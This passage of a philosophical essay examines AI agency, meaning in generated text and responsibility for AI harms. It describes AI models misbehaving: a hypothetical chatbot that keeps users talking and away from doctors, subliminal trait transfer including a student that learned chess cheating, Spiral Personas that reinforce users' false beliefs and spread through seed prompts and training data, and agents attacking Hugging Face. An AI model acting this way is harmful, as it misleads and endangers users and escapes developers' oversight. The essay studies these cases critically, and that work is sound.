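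The comparison is apt in some ways, but it doesn't support the further claim that current systems lack even basic agency. A woman raised to believe she must always obey her husband has values that are not fully her own, yet she still acts on them. If models resemble her, they may have aims, though not authentic ones. The word "impose" also fits some learned aims better than others. Developers impose a polite style when they reward polite answers, but nobody imposed long conversations on the talkative program in this sense, because nobody wanted them. That doesn't make the tendency authentic, since the program didn't choose it either.

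Their other reason for denying basic agency is that current systems only pursue objectives people programmed in advance. This reason is no stronger, since the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, even though reaching it was the only outcome its researchers had specified.

Chai and Railton agree that people still mostly specify the goals of AI systems, but they don't think agency requires this. Animals and people form and modify their final goals as well as their plans. Chai and Railton suggest this is useful because an agent with more hard-wired responses is less able to adapt when circumstances change. They also mention recent methods that let a model keep learning while it carries out a task, which would make some systems less static than Formosa and colleagues suppose.

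Continued learning would still not amount to the reflection Formosa and colleagues have in mind. A program that keeps learning from ratings may switch from prolonging conversations to flattering users without ever assessing either aim. To test whether it can assess its aims, researchers could show it evidence that its long conversations were keeping people from seeing a doctor, without telling it to act on that evidence. If it carried on, either it couldn't reconsider its aim or it gave the evidence no weight. If it began telling people to see a doctor, it might have revised its aim for a reason, or it might have learned in training to do whatever a researcher seems to want.

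## What AI-generated content does after it is released

The developers of the talkative program can retrain it or switch it off, but this doesn't change the replies that users have already posted elsewhere. People may read them, other developers may train new models on them, and users may paste them into other chatbots. The replies can have these effects even if the program no longer runs, so we can ask whether they have any agency without first deciding whether the program does.

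### Text that nobody meant

Suppose a tourist office publishes a website written by a language model without checking it. One page includes the sentence "The last ferry leaves at nine from the pier by the bank." The last ferry actually leaves at eight, and a family who relied on the page has to spend the night on an island. It seems obvious that the sentence meant something false, even though nobody at the office meant it and the model may not have meant anything.

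Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued in "Against Theory" (1982) that a text means what its author intended, so a text nobody meant has no meaning. They imagined someone walking on a beach who finds marks in the sand that spell out the first stanza of a Wordsworth poem. The walker reads it without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza. The walker must now decide whether some agent is writing, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or whether the marks are an accident. Knapp and Michaels held that accidental marks would only look like words and would leave readers nothing to interpret.

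Ambiguity makes this view more plausible than it first sounds. "The bank" could mean a place that keeps money or the edge of a river. If an employee had written the sentence, we could ask her which she meant. English allows both readings, and a map can show us only which one would be useful. But the sentence still rules out a great deal, since neither reading gives the departure time as eight. The lack of an author may therefore make a text's meaning less definite without removing it.

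Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defended something close to the opposite view in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024). They drew on a philosophical tradition in which what a word refers to depends mainly on its history in a community, and much less on what is in the speaker's head. For example, someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano can still talk about him, because she picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to him. The text a model learns from has a similar history, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

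The waves would have left the same marks if nobody had ever spoken English, whereas the model wrote "ferry" because people have used that word to talk about ferries. A defender of Knapp and Michaels can reply that a person who says "Peano" at least intends to use the name as others do, and that a model may have no such intention. But intending to use a name as others do is a much weaker requirement than intending the whole message, and the family has good reason to call the sentence false whether or not the model meets it.

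McCormack, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Poet*, suggest that each output is a statistical accumulation of the intentions of everyone whose writing was in the training data. However, when a model writes about a particular ferry, people who wrote about other ferries did not intend to say anything about that one. The device they built avoids this problem by producing poetry. Users arrange magnetic words into a short poem, and OpenAI's GPT-4 answers in poetic language on a small screen. They chose poetry partly because there is no wrong way to write a poem, which leaves readers freer to find their own meaning than someone who is trying to catch a ferry.

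The family also assumed that somebody had looked at a timetable, the kind of inference from an object to an agent that Gell described. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, warn that generated text looks like finished knowledge even when nobody has done the usual checking. In their view, a model automates one phase of writing, the production of plausible text, and that text can have serious consequences although the model has no understanding or commitment. They therefore want to study the whole practice in which people prompt, read, check and use such text. This explains well why the family trusted the page, but not what made the sentence false, since it would have been false even if nobody had read it.

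### Traits that pass through training data

A model can learn something from generated text that no reader would find there, as Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in "Subliminal Learning" (2025). *Nature* published a later version in 2026.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers give one model, the teacher, a hidden instruction such as "You love owls." They show it a few numbers and ask for at most ten more. They discard every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tune another model, the student, on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. When the researchers later ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

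Cloud and colleagues tested whether the effect came from certain numbers being somehow associated with owls. They shuffled the teacher's numbers among its answers, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that this sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier finding that the preference for owls passed between copies of one base model but not between different ones, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model made by Alibaba.

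Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for this. If a student starts from the teacher's original weights and learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, then under certain conditions the student changes in a direction aligned with the teacher's change, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

An invented model with two weights, a and b, illustrates how this can happen. Suppose its tendency to write certain numbers is a + b and its preference for owls is b. The teacher and student are copies of this model, with both weights starting at 0. Raising the teacher's b to 1 gives it a preference for owls and also raises its a + b to 1. The student is then trained only on the teacher's numbers until its own a + b is 1. Each weight affects the numbers equally, so training raises each to 0.5, which also raises the student's preference for owls to 0.5. In a different model,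 the preference for owls might be a − b, and the same training would leave it at 0.

The numbers therefore pass on a love of owls only to a student whose weights connect numbers and owls in a suitable way. They don't contain it in the way that the ferry sentence contains a departure time. They are more like Gell's landmine than his shield, because nobody has to interpret them.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), for example, describes a preference for cats passing between copies of a Qwen model. Researchers disagree, however, about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it results from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.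 But Feng and colleagues found that this depended on the amount of data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student model with all its weights trainable named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a student with the smallest LoRA addition. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student acquired the preference strongly.

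Nief and colleagues found another limit that may matter more in practice. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and included Qwen's standard opening instruction in every training prompt. When the test prompts also included the instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers. Without it, the student did so in 12.9 per cent, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues used the standard instruction in both training and testing, so their results don't show whether the effect persists without it. Nief and colleagues also found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1.

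Tang and colleagues examined whether the teacher and student need to share a base model. They used small Pythia models so they could vary the random starting weights and the order of the original training data separately. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
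|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Each gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general command of language. Another result from the same study complicates the shuffling test. In three Pythia models, artificial sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number still produced between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect.

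Preferences may transfer between different models more easily through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. A filtering model was told the preference and removed any answer in which it found even a subtle sign of it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including students from other model families. Later work found that people and models could often detect faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, so this case lies somewhere between the ferry sentence and the numbers.

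A fondness for an animal is a simple trait, and more complicated ones have proved harder to pass on. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) got a meaningful effect from the original method in only one of four models, and it failed to pass on the opinion that AI is superior to humans. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Researchers can often induce a trait by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity. Blank and colleagues think the student learns such a pattern from the numbers. They found that when no steering vector could induce a fondness for an animal, such as the raccoon or the giraffe, that fondness didn't transfer either.

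Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that models can pass on more than preferences. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, while a student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6 per cent. A modified training method raised accuracy to 59.8 per cent, above the 48.8 per cent reached with the best steering vector they could find, so Blank and colleagues' explanation seems incomplete. In another experiment, a student trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model. But this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each step, which a developer who collects text from the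 web wouldn't have.

These results might also apply to tendencies that nobody wanted. Suppose the developers of the talkative program use its answers to train a successor from the same base model. Even if they remove every conversation in which it steers someone away from a doctor, they might still pass on some of the tendency. Nobody has shown this for a tendency like that one, which is more complicated than loving owls. If it did happen, the successor would have an aim that its developers had tried to keep out. The answers would have changed the successor because of how its training worked, not because they pursued anything.

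### Prompts and personas that people repost

Generated text can also spread because users pass it on. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. Many users believed they had "awakened" a conscious persona in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Lopez calls these Spiral Personas because they had similar interests, including consciousness, recursion and above all spirals. Users posted long statements on the personas' behalf, and some eventually let the persona write nearly all their comments.

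Several kinds of text helped the personas spread. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" store the details of one persona so that a user can restart it, perhaps on another company's model. Users also published manifestos, many explicitly meant to get these ideas into the training data of future models.

Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. She thinks the main cause was the 27 March update to GPT-4o rather than the notoriously flattering release of 28 April, which came after the increase. She also lists drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors of who was affected.

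Her observations are detailed, but she did not count cases systematically. She looked for accounts that fitted a pattern, so the similarities among them partly result from how she chose them. She had no control group of comparable users who didn't develop a Spiral Persona, so her list of predictors is only an impression. People who post constantly about their chatbot are also much easier to find than people who talk to it in private.

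The timing doesn't show that the personas spread from user to user, either. An update that reached millions of people at once could have produced similar personas in many separate conversations. Lopez herself thinks that GPT-4o was almost the only model that brought out Spiral Personas when users weren't looking for them.

The seeds are better evidence of copying. Lopez tried a few of them on the later ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a persona that felt right to her. But she also thinks it is relatively easy to get a Spiral Persona from almost any model if one tries. To find out whether a seed's wording matters, someone would have to compare it with a plain request for a mystical character and have judges rate the results without knowing which prompt produced them.

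Lopez calls most of these relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforce users' false beliefs, though she says that many cases are harmless and that one persona may have prevented a suicide. A reader commenting on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objects that the users may believe they are helping fellow sentient beings in danger, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. It could be both, just as a reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is behaving as a good parent even though the cuckoo is a parasite. Whether a persona is a parasite depends on whether it harms the user, and we can't tell from Lopez's evidence how often that happens.

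### Content as a replicator

The comparison with parasites belongs to a broader view of culture. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins called anything that gets copied a replicator. He suggested that tunes, catchphrases and ideas are replicators too, and named them memes. Memes that last longer and are copied more often and more accurately become more common, as genes with those traits do. Dennett added that a meme can spread without benefiting its hosts. Susan Blackmore developed the theory of memes in *The Meme Machine* (1999), and later argued that information which machines copy, vary and select without people would be a new kind of replicator.

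A chain letter shows why it can be useful to speak of a text's interests. Suppose one version threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain, and each copy leads on average to 1.2 new ones. Each copy of a politer version leads to 0.9. Starting from 100 copies of each, the tenth round will produce about 100 × 1.2¹⁰ = 619 copies of the threatening letter and 100 × 0.9¹⁰ = 35 of the polite one. Someone who assumed that chain letters want to spread would correctly predict that the surviving ones contain threats, even though letters want nothing and people copied the threatening one only to avoid bad luck.

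In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas applies this way of thinking to Spiral Personas. Lopez regards the persona as the agent and the model as the material it runs on. Douglas thinks the pattern of information behind the persona is what replicates, and that the persona is more like a symptom. Like a virus, the pattern cannot move or act by itself. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern that produced it spread in ways that harmed its users. If users protect a chatbot that seems to suffer, selection might favour patterns whose personas appear to suffer, regardless of what is happening inside the model.

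Douglas bases his predictions on how different parasites spread. A persona that depends on one long relationship needs a user who can keep coming back, so it should become less harmful. A pattern that spreads through posts can do more harm, because it needs the user only until the posts are up. One that spreads through training data can do still more, because the text stays online whatever happens to the user. He therefore expected distinct strains to develop for different routes within about a year. He would count it against the theory if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, or if single personas used many routes at once.

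Douglas usefully committed himself in advance, but a difference between strains wouldn't be enough to confirm the theory. People who want a companion and people who want an audience would use chatbots differently even if no text ever spread between them. The theory needs evidence that some variants became more common because they were copied more often.

For selection to accumulate, copies must also resemble their originals closely enough. A seed pasted into a post is a perfect copy, but the persona it produces varies with the model and the conversation. Douglas notes that such patterns can also recombine freely, unlike most parasites. Training copies traits even less exactly. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquired a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. Nief and colleagues noticed that when a teacher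 loved wolves, its students often named the wolverine. Transfer between text and images can also be partial. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a student to interpret the prompts for an image generator, which then drew the student's animal more often, but not its colour or style.

Accurate copying wouldn't make a love of owls a successful replicator, because developers have no reason to prefer teacher models that love owls. But selection could favour a tendency to keep users talking, even if no developer did. If a model with that tendency produced more text that people posted online, more of its text would end up in the training data for later models. This is speculation, and the weak transfer of traits between different base models counts against it.

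Spiral Personas could also arise without their text spreading. A reader commenting on Douglas's essay points out that vaguely spiritual writing holds some people's attention extremely well. A model trained to win users' approval might learn to produce such writing whenever a user seemed receptive. The resemblance among the personas would then come from a reward, as the talkative program's long conversations did, and the seeds would only trigger behavior the model had already learned.

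Even if some content replicates, its "interests" are only a summary of what has tended to get it copied. On Millikan's account, though, this history of copying gives the content's features a function. The function of the chain letter's threat is to get the letter copied, even if somebody first added it as a joke. A text can therefore have a purpose beyond its maker's without being an agent.

### Whether copied content can act

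A seed prompt does badly on all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency. It doesn't mark itself off from its surroundings, because people and computers set where the text begins and ends and keep it in existence. It isn't the source of its own spread, because users and computers copy it. It also has no norm of its own that it could fail to meet, so a prompt that nobody reposts is rare but hasn't failed at anything.

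Kenton and colleagues' test gives the same result. Suppose Reddit started deleting every post that contains the word "spiral". A person who wanted to spread a seed would replace the word, but the seed would still contain "spiral" until someone edited it. The ferry sentence would also keep giving the wrong time, no matter how many families were stranded because of it.

Although a single seed can't change, a population of seeds could adapt to the ban, because versions without the forbidden word would survive and become more common. Kenton and colleagues treated a thermostat and the process that created it as together forming an agent, and one could say the same of the seeds and the process that copies and selects them. But users also design and test seeds deliberately. If a user noticed the deletions and replaced "spiral" with "helix", her intention would explain the change without the need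 to give the seeds an aim as well. Douglas recognises this difficulty and suggests that if personas do learn to get around countermeasures, researchers should look back at whether the new methods seem to come from careful reasoning or from selection.

The loop of texts, users and chatbots has a better claim to agency than any text in it, because the loop can respond to obstacles and helps keep itself going, which looks a little like a bacterium keeping itself alive. For example, when a company replaces a model, users can restart the persona by loading a text called a spore into another model.

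The likeness is limited, though. The loop has no clear boundary, since the same chatbots also write tax advice and birthday poems, and their companies keep them running for reasons unrelated to spirals. Users restore a persona because they are fond of it or think it deserves to live, and that aim is theirs even if the persona encouraged it. The loop isn't a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, since its members needn't know of one another or share a plan. To count the loop as an agent with its own aim, we would need to see it adjust in ways that promote its spread and that no participant's aims explain.

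To look for such adjustments, researchers could have several chatbots write seeds and let simulated users decide which ones to repost. In one version of the experiment, the chatbots would base each new round of seeds on those that users had reposted most. In the other, they would write every round from scratch. If seeds became more successful only in the first version, copying would explain the improvement better than the chatbots' general skill at writing popular prompts. The researchers could then change what users liked to repost, without telling the chatbots, and see whether the seeds changed to match. They would also have to check the chatbots' reasoning, because a chatbot could work out what users now wanted and plan the change itself.

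## Who is responsible when agency is distributed

The family who missed the last ferry will want somebody to pay for their night on the island. The tourist office can say that nobody there wrote the sentence. The model's developer can say that it knew nothing about the ferry, and neither can name the people whose writing gave the model its confident tone. The practical objection to spreading agency over people and things is that it gives everyone an excuse, and here all the excuses are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility gets harder to trace when people and technology share tasks and affect one another. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, complains that "distributed" too often turns into "diffused", so that everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility. Timaite and Castelle call a deliberate version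 of this agency washing.

Being responsible for something can mean causing it, deserving blame for it, or owing compensation for it, and these do not always occur together. A storm is responsible for a fallen tree only in the sense that it caused the fall. A careful shopper who trips and breaks a vase can owe compensation without deserving blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would do harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.

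With ordinary machines, he thought, control passes from the manufacturer to the user through the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the user is responsible for what happens when she uses it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is, because users don't expect candles to explode.

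A machine that learns has no such manual. Matthias imagined a lift in an office tower that learns by trial and error where to wait. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. No operator told the lift to do this. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias reached the same conclusion about a Mars rover and a robot pet, in cases much like those Popa calls design failures.

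He listed five conditions that together produce the gap:

- Programmers no longer write a machine's behaviour line by line, and can't inspect what it has learned for errors.
- The machine's surroundings shape its behaviour as well as its original program.
- The machine has to keep learning while it works, so it will make mistakes while it works.
- People can't supervise it, because it is too fast, because it has information they lack, or because supervision costs too much.
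- Society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

The first four conditions take control away from people. The fifth closes the obvious way out, which is to stop using the machines.

Today's language models fit the list only partly, since most have stopped learning by the time they are released. They can still behave unpredictably, as the CoinRun agent did. The fourth condition is weaker than it looks, because "too expensive to supervise" describes someone's decision about money. The fifth is a claim about society as a whole, and it hardly applies to a tourist office that could have asked an employee to type out a timetable.

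People can also predict that a certain kind of mistake will happen without being able to predict each instance. A dog's owner can't say whom it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite and can keep it on a lead. Matthias rejected statistical knowledge as an answer, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But a manufacturer that knows 3 per cent don't can install an alarm, warn its customers and buy insurance. Matthias conceded in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers. He called this a different point, but it seems closer to the main one. Nobody at OpenAI planned the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, but people there decided how many agents to run and for how long.

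This reply doesn't cover every case. If developers test a system as well as anyone knows how and warn its users, but it still does a kind of harm that nobody had imagined, blaming them would be unfair. But Matthias himself wrote that when an accident is no one's fault, such as the loss of a remote-controlled rover in a sandstorm, societies spread the cost through taxes and insurance. People who are harmed can therefore be compensated even when no one is to blame. Matthias discussed moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

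### Responsibility without fault

Floridi's proposal addresses harm caused by actions that are harmless individually. Alice and Bob may each do what they intend and together cause an outcome that neither intended. If responsibility depends only on intention, nobody is responsible for that outcome. Floridi proposes starting with those affected, asking whether the outcome left them better or worse off, and then working back to its causes.

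In Floridi's scheme, someone first identifies the harmful outcome and the network of agents that brought it about. Every agent in the network then counts as fully responsible, whatever it intended or knew, unless it shows that it wasn't involved. The agents change what they do, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable. Floridi took the idea partly from strict liability, the legal rule under which the keeper of an animal or the maker of a defective product may have to pay for damage even if they weren't careless. He adds that everyone should know in advance how responsibility will be assigned, and know that the others know it, so that they restrain themselves and one another before any harm occurs.

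Two Dutch cases show how the default works and when it doesn't apply. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held all three cyclists who rode abreast entirely responsible, including the two who had been riding legally until the third joined them, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored alongside three others where the limit was three. The same court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to correct the violation.

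Floridi partly accepts the objection that this scheme is unfair to people who meant no harm. He says that some responsibility is tragic, and that people already live with the idea that they must answer for how their actions turn out, even through bad luck. He also thinks the rule is less unfair when it is public, because its purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish. He replies to those who find the scheme unrealistic that people already blame ministers and chief executives for mistakes they knew nothing about, and that his version would divide responsibility more finely.

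He takes the danger of excessive caution more seriously. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, while reckless ones might rely on others to give way. His remedies include holding reckless people individually responsible as well, adjusting each agent's share to its ability to avoid the harm, and insurance. He admits in a note that a successful executive can challenge a boss's bad decision more easily than a young employee can.

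Floridi calls his method back propagation, after the procedure used to adjust a neural network's weights in training. But that procedure adjusts each weight according to how much it affects the error, so the comparison supports his adjusted shares of responsibility more than his default of holding everyone fully responsible.

Image generators create a further difficulty for the rule. Suppose a generator produces a libellous picture of a local politician, in a style it learned partly from a living painter. The painter is fully responsible by default, because she belongs to the network that caused the picture. Public knowledge of the rule won't help her, because she may not know that her paintings are in the data, whereas a cyclist can see who is riding beside him. The ruling on the boats suggests that she should not be held responsible, since she could have done nothing about the picture.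 That is surely right, but it makes her responsibility depend on whether she could have prevented the harm rather than on her place in the network.

### Holding the whole responsible

In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, the anthropologist F. Allan Hanson (2009) goes further than Floridi, arguing that responsibility belongs to an "extended agency" that includes things as well as people. When a student finds a book through a library's online catalogue, Hanson says, the student, the database and the computers do it together. Suppose two people plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson holds the two people and the car responsible as a whole, though not the car by itself. He accepts that moral responsibility requires awareness and free choice, which only the two people have, but he points out that it also requires the deed,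 and that the deed needed the car.

Hanson answers the objection that nobody punishes cars by arguing that courts decide on guilt before punishment, so punishment can't be what makes someone responsible. He adds that people often do act against a combination of a person and a thing, as when a parent takes a toy away from a child who is misusing it, or a court takes away a dangerous driver's licence. A regulator could likewise forbid a company to run a certain AI model unsupervised while allowing the company and the model to carry on separately.

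A critic could also say that the car is only causally responsible, while the people are both causally and morally responsible. Hanson replies that with learning systems, it may become impossible to sort out who did what, and then the only option is to hold the whole responsible. He also asks us to imagine a girl who learns to ride a bicycle, later drives a car, and eventually becomes president with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility grows enormously although she is the same person, because, he says, a different extended agency is responsible each time.

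Neither answer is convincing. The president has more responsibility because she can do more harm, and this explanation doesn't require counting the missiles as part of the responsible agent. Hanson admits that the difficulty of sorting out contributions is practical, and better records might remove it.

Hanson's main argument also proves too much. The murder couldn't have happened without the victim running into the street. If everything the murder required shares responsibility for it, the victim is part of the agency responsible for killing him. Hanson could exclude the victim because he didn't knowingly take part, but that reason would also exclude the car.

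### Measuring causal contributions

Both proposals leave out how much each contributor mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a way to measure this. The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. The test fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single voter made a difference, yet the voters obviously elected him. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how many other things would have to change before a particular voter did make a difference. If that number is k, the voter's degree of responsibility is

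1/(k + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before a given voter's vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, k would have been 0 for each of the six winning voters, and each would have scored 1. Anyone who isn't a cause scores 0.

Suppose three AI systems handle a hospital's records, all three malfunction, and patients' data leak out. The scores depend on how many malfunctions it took to cause the leak:

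| Malfunctions needed | Other changes needed (k) | Score of each system | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In the first row, the leak would depend on any one system only if the other two had worked properly. In the last row, the leak already depends on each system. The scores therefore do not add up to a fixed total, so nobody could use them directly to divide a bill. By this measure, adding contributors does not always dilute responsibility. If all three malfunctions were necessary, each system is as responsible as if it had caused the leak alone.

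The measure gives a score of 1 to both a voter in a 100–99 election and the only voter in a 1–0 election, though most people would think the first less responsible. Chockler and Halpern also consider weighting contributions by size. For example, if one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and either load would have broken it, the weighted scores are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1/2 each. But if it took both loads to break the porch, each person scores 1 regardless of the weights.

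Responsibility scores can also depend on which possibilities we consider. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers hadn't. Suzy scores 1 if we allow the possibility that Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if we rule that out because he never misses.

The power station that supplied the hospital's computers would also score 1, since there would have been no leak without electricity. A later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), discusses a refinement that accounts for what is normal or typical, which is known to affect what people pick out as a cause. This could distinguish the electricity supply, which is normal in a hospital, from the software malfunction, which isn't supposed to happen.

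None of these scores measures blame, because they take no account of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected to have, given what she believed before she acted:

blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

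The same calculation works for the leak. Suppose that before an engineer switched on one of the three systems, she thought there was a 90 per cent chance that doing so would be harmless, a 4 per cent chance of a leak that needed all three systems, and a 6 per cent chance of a leak that any one of them could cause alone. Her degree of blame is 0.9 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 1/3 = 0.06. If the leak turns out to have needed all three malfunctions, her system's degree of responsibility is 1. If an ordinary test would have shown her in advance that this leak was certain, her blame also rises to 1, because Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use what someone ought to have known.

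In these terms, Matthias's gap consists of cases where the degree of responsibility is high but the degree of blame stays low, even counting everything the people involved ought to have known. Chockler and Halpern don't claim that their measures are enough to answer moral questions, which also depend on people's intentions and on what else they could have done.

### How the law deals with harm

Courts often ignore such fractions. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern report that under joint and several liability, a standard principle in American law, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. The same rule would protect the victims of a leak if one of the three companies behind it went bankrupt.

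The case of Air Canada's chatbot is much like that of the false ferry time. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. A page linked from the chatbot's answer gave the correct rule.

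In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars to a customer its chatbot had misinformed. Damages made up 650.88 dollars of this, and the rest was interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that the airline owed the customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

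The decision shows that the question of agency may matter little in practice. The tribunal didn't have to ask whether the chatbot had goals or had learned anything, and Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision doesn't refute Matthias, because nobody argued that the mistake was unforeseeable. As Business Law Today points out, it also comes from a tribunal, not a court, so it carries less authority than its fame suggests. The ferry family could rely on similar reasoning, but they would have to show that a tourist office owes a duty of care to people who read its website for free.

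California has turned the tribunal's main point into a statute. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the state assembly gave the bill its final approval by 78 votes to 0, and it became law in October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

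The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for state senators, explains that companies have a reason to prevent harm if they expect to pay for it. It concedes that no defendant is known to have used this defence successfully. Its only example of an attempt is Air Canada's, and it repeats a news report that attributes the phrase about a separate legal entity to the airline, when the phrase was the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument implied. The law is therefore mainly a precaution.

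The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. The final text lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and who else was at fault. It also doesn't create new liability, since the person suing still has to prove her case.

This leaves room for much of Matthias's argument. Suppose the talkative program steers a user away from calling a doctor, he becomes seriously ill, and he sues its developers in California. They can't defend themselves by saying that the program acted autonomously, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen it would learn to do this. That argument is harder to defend now than in 2004, because researchers have since published many experiments in which training produced behaviour that nobody wanted. Developers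 ought to know to look for unwanted habits, even if they don't know which ones a program has picked up.

### Agency without authorship

The law on authorship might offer clearer evidence about machines, because an author gets credit for making something. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing a system he called the Creativity Machine as its only author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did an appeals court in Washington in March 2025.

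The appeals court relied on provisions of the Copyright Act that tie the length of copyright to an author's lifetime, provide for the author's heirs, and require a signature to transfer ownership. These rules make little sense for a machine, and the act elsewhere treats machines as tools that authors use. Thaler also compared the system to an employee, because American law can treat an employer as the author of what its employees make. The court answered that this rule doesn't remove the need for a human creator. It declined to consider his claim that he was himself the author, because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office in time. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2026, so the ruling stands.

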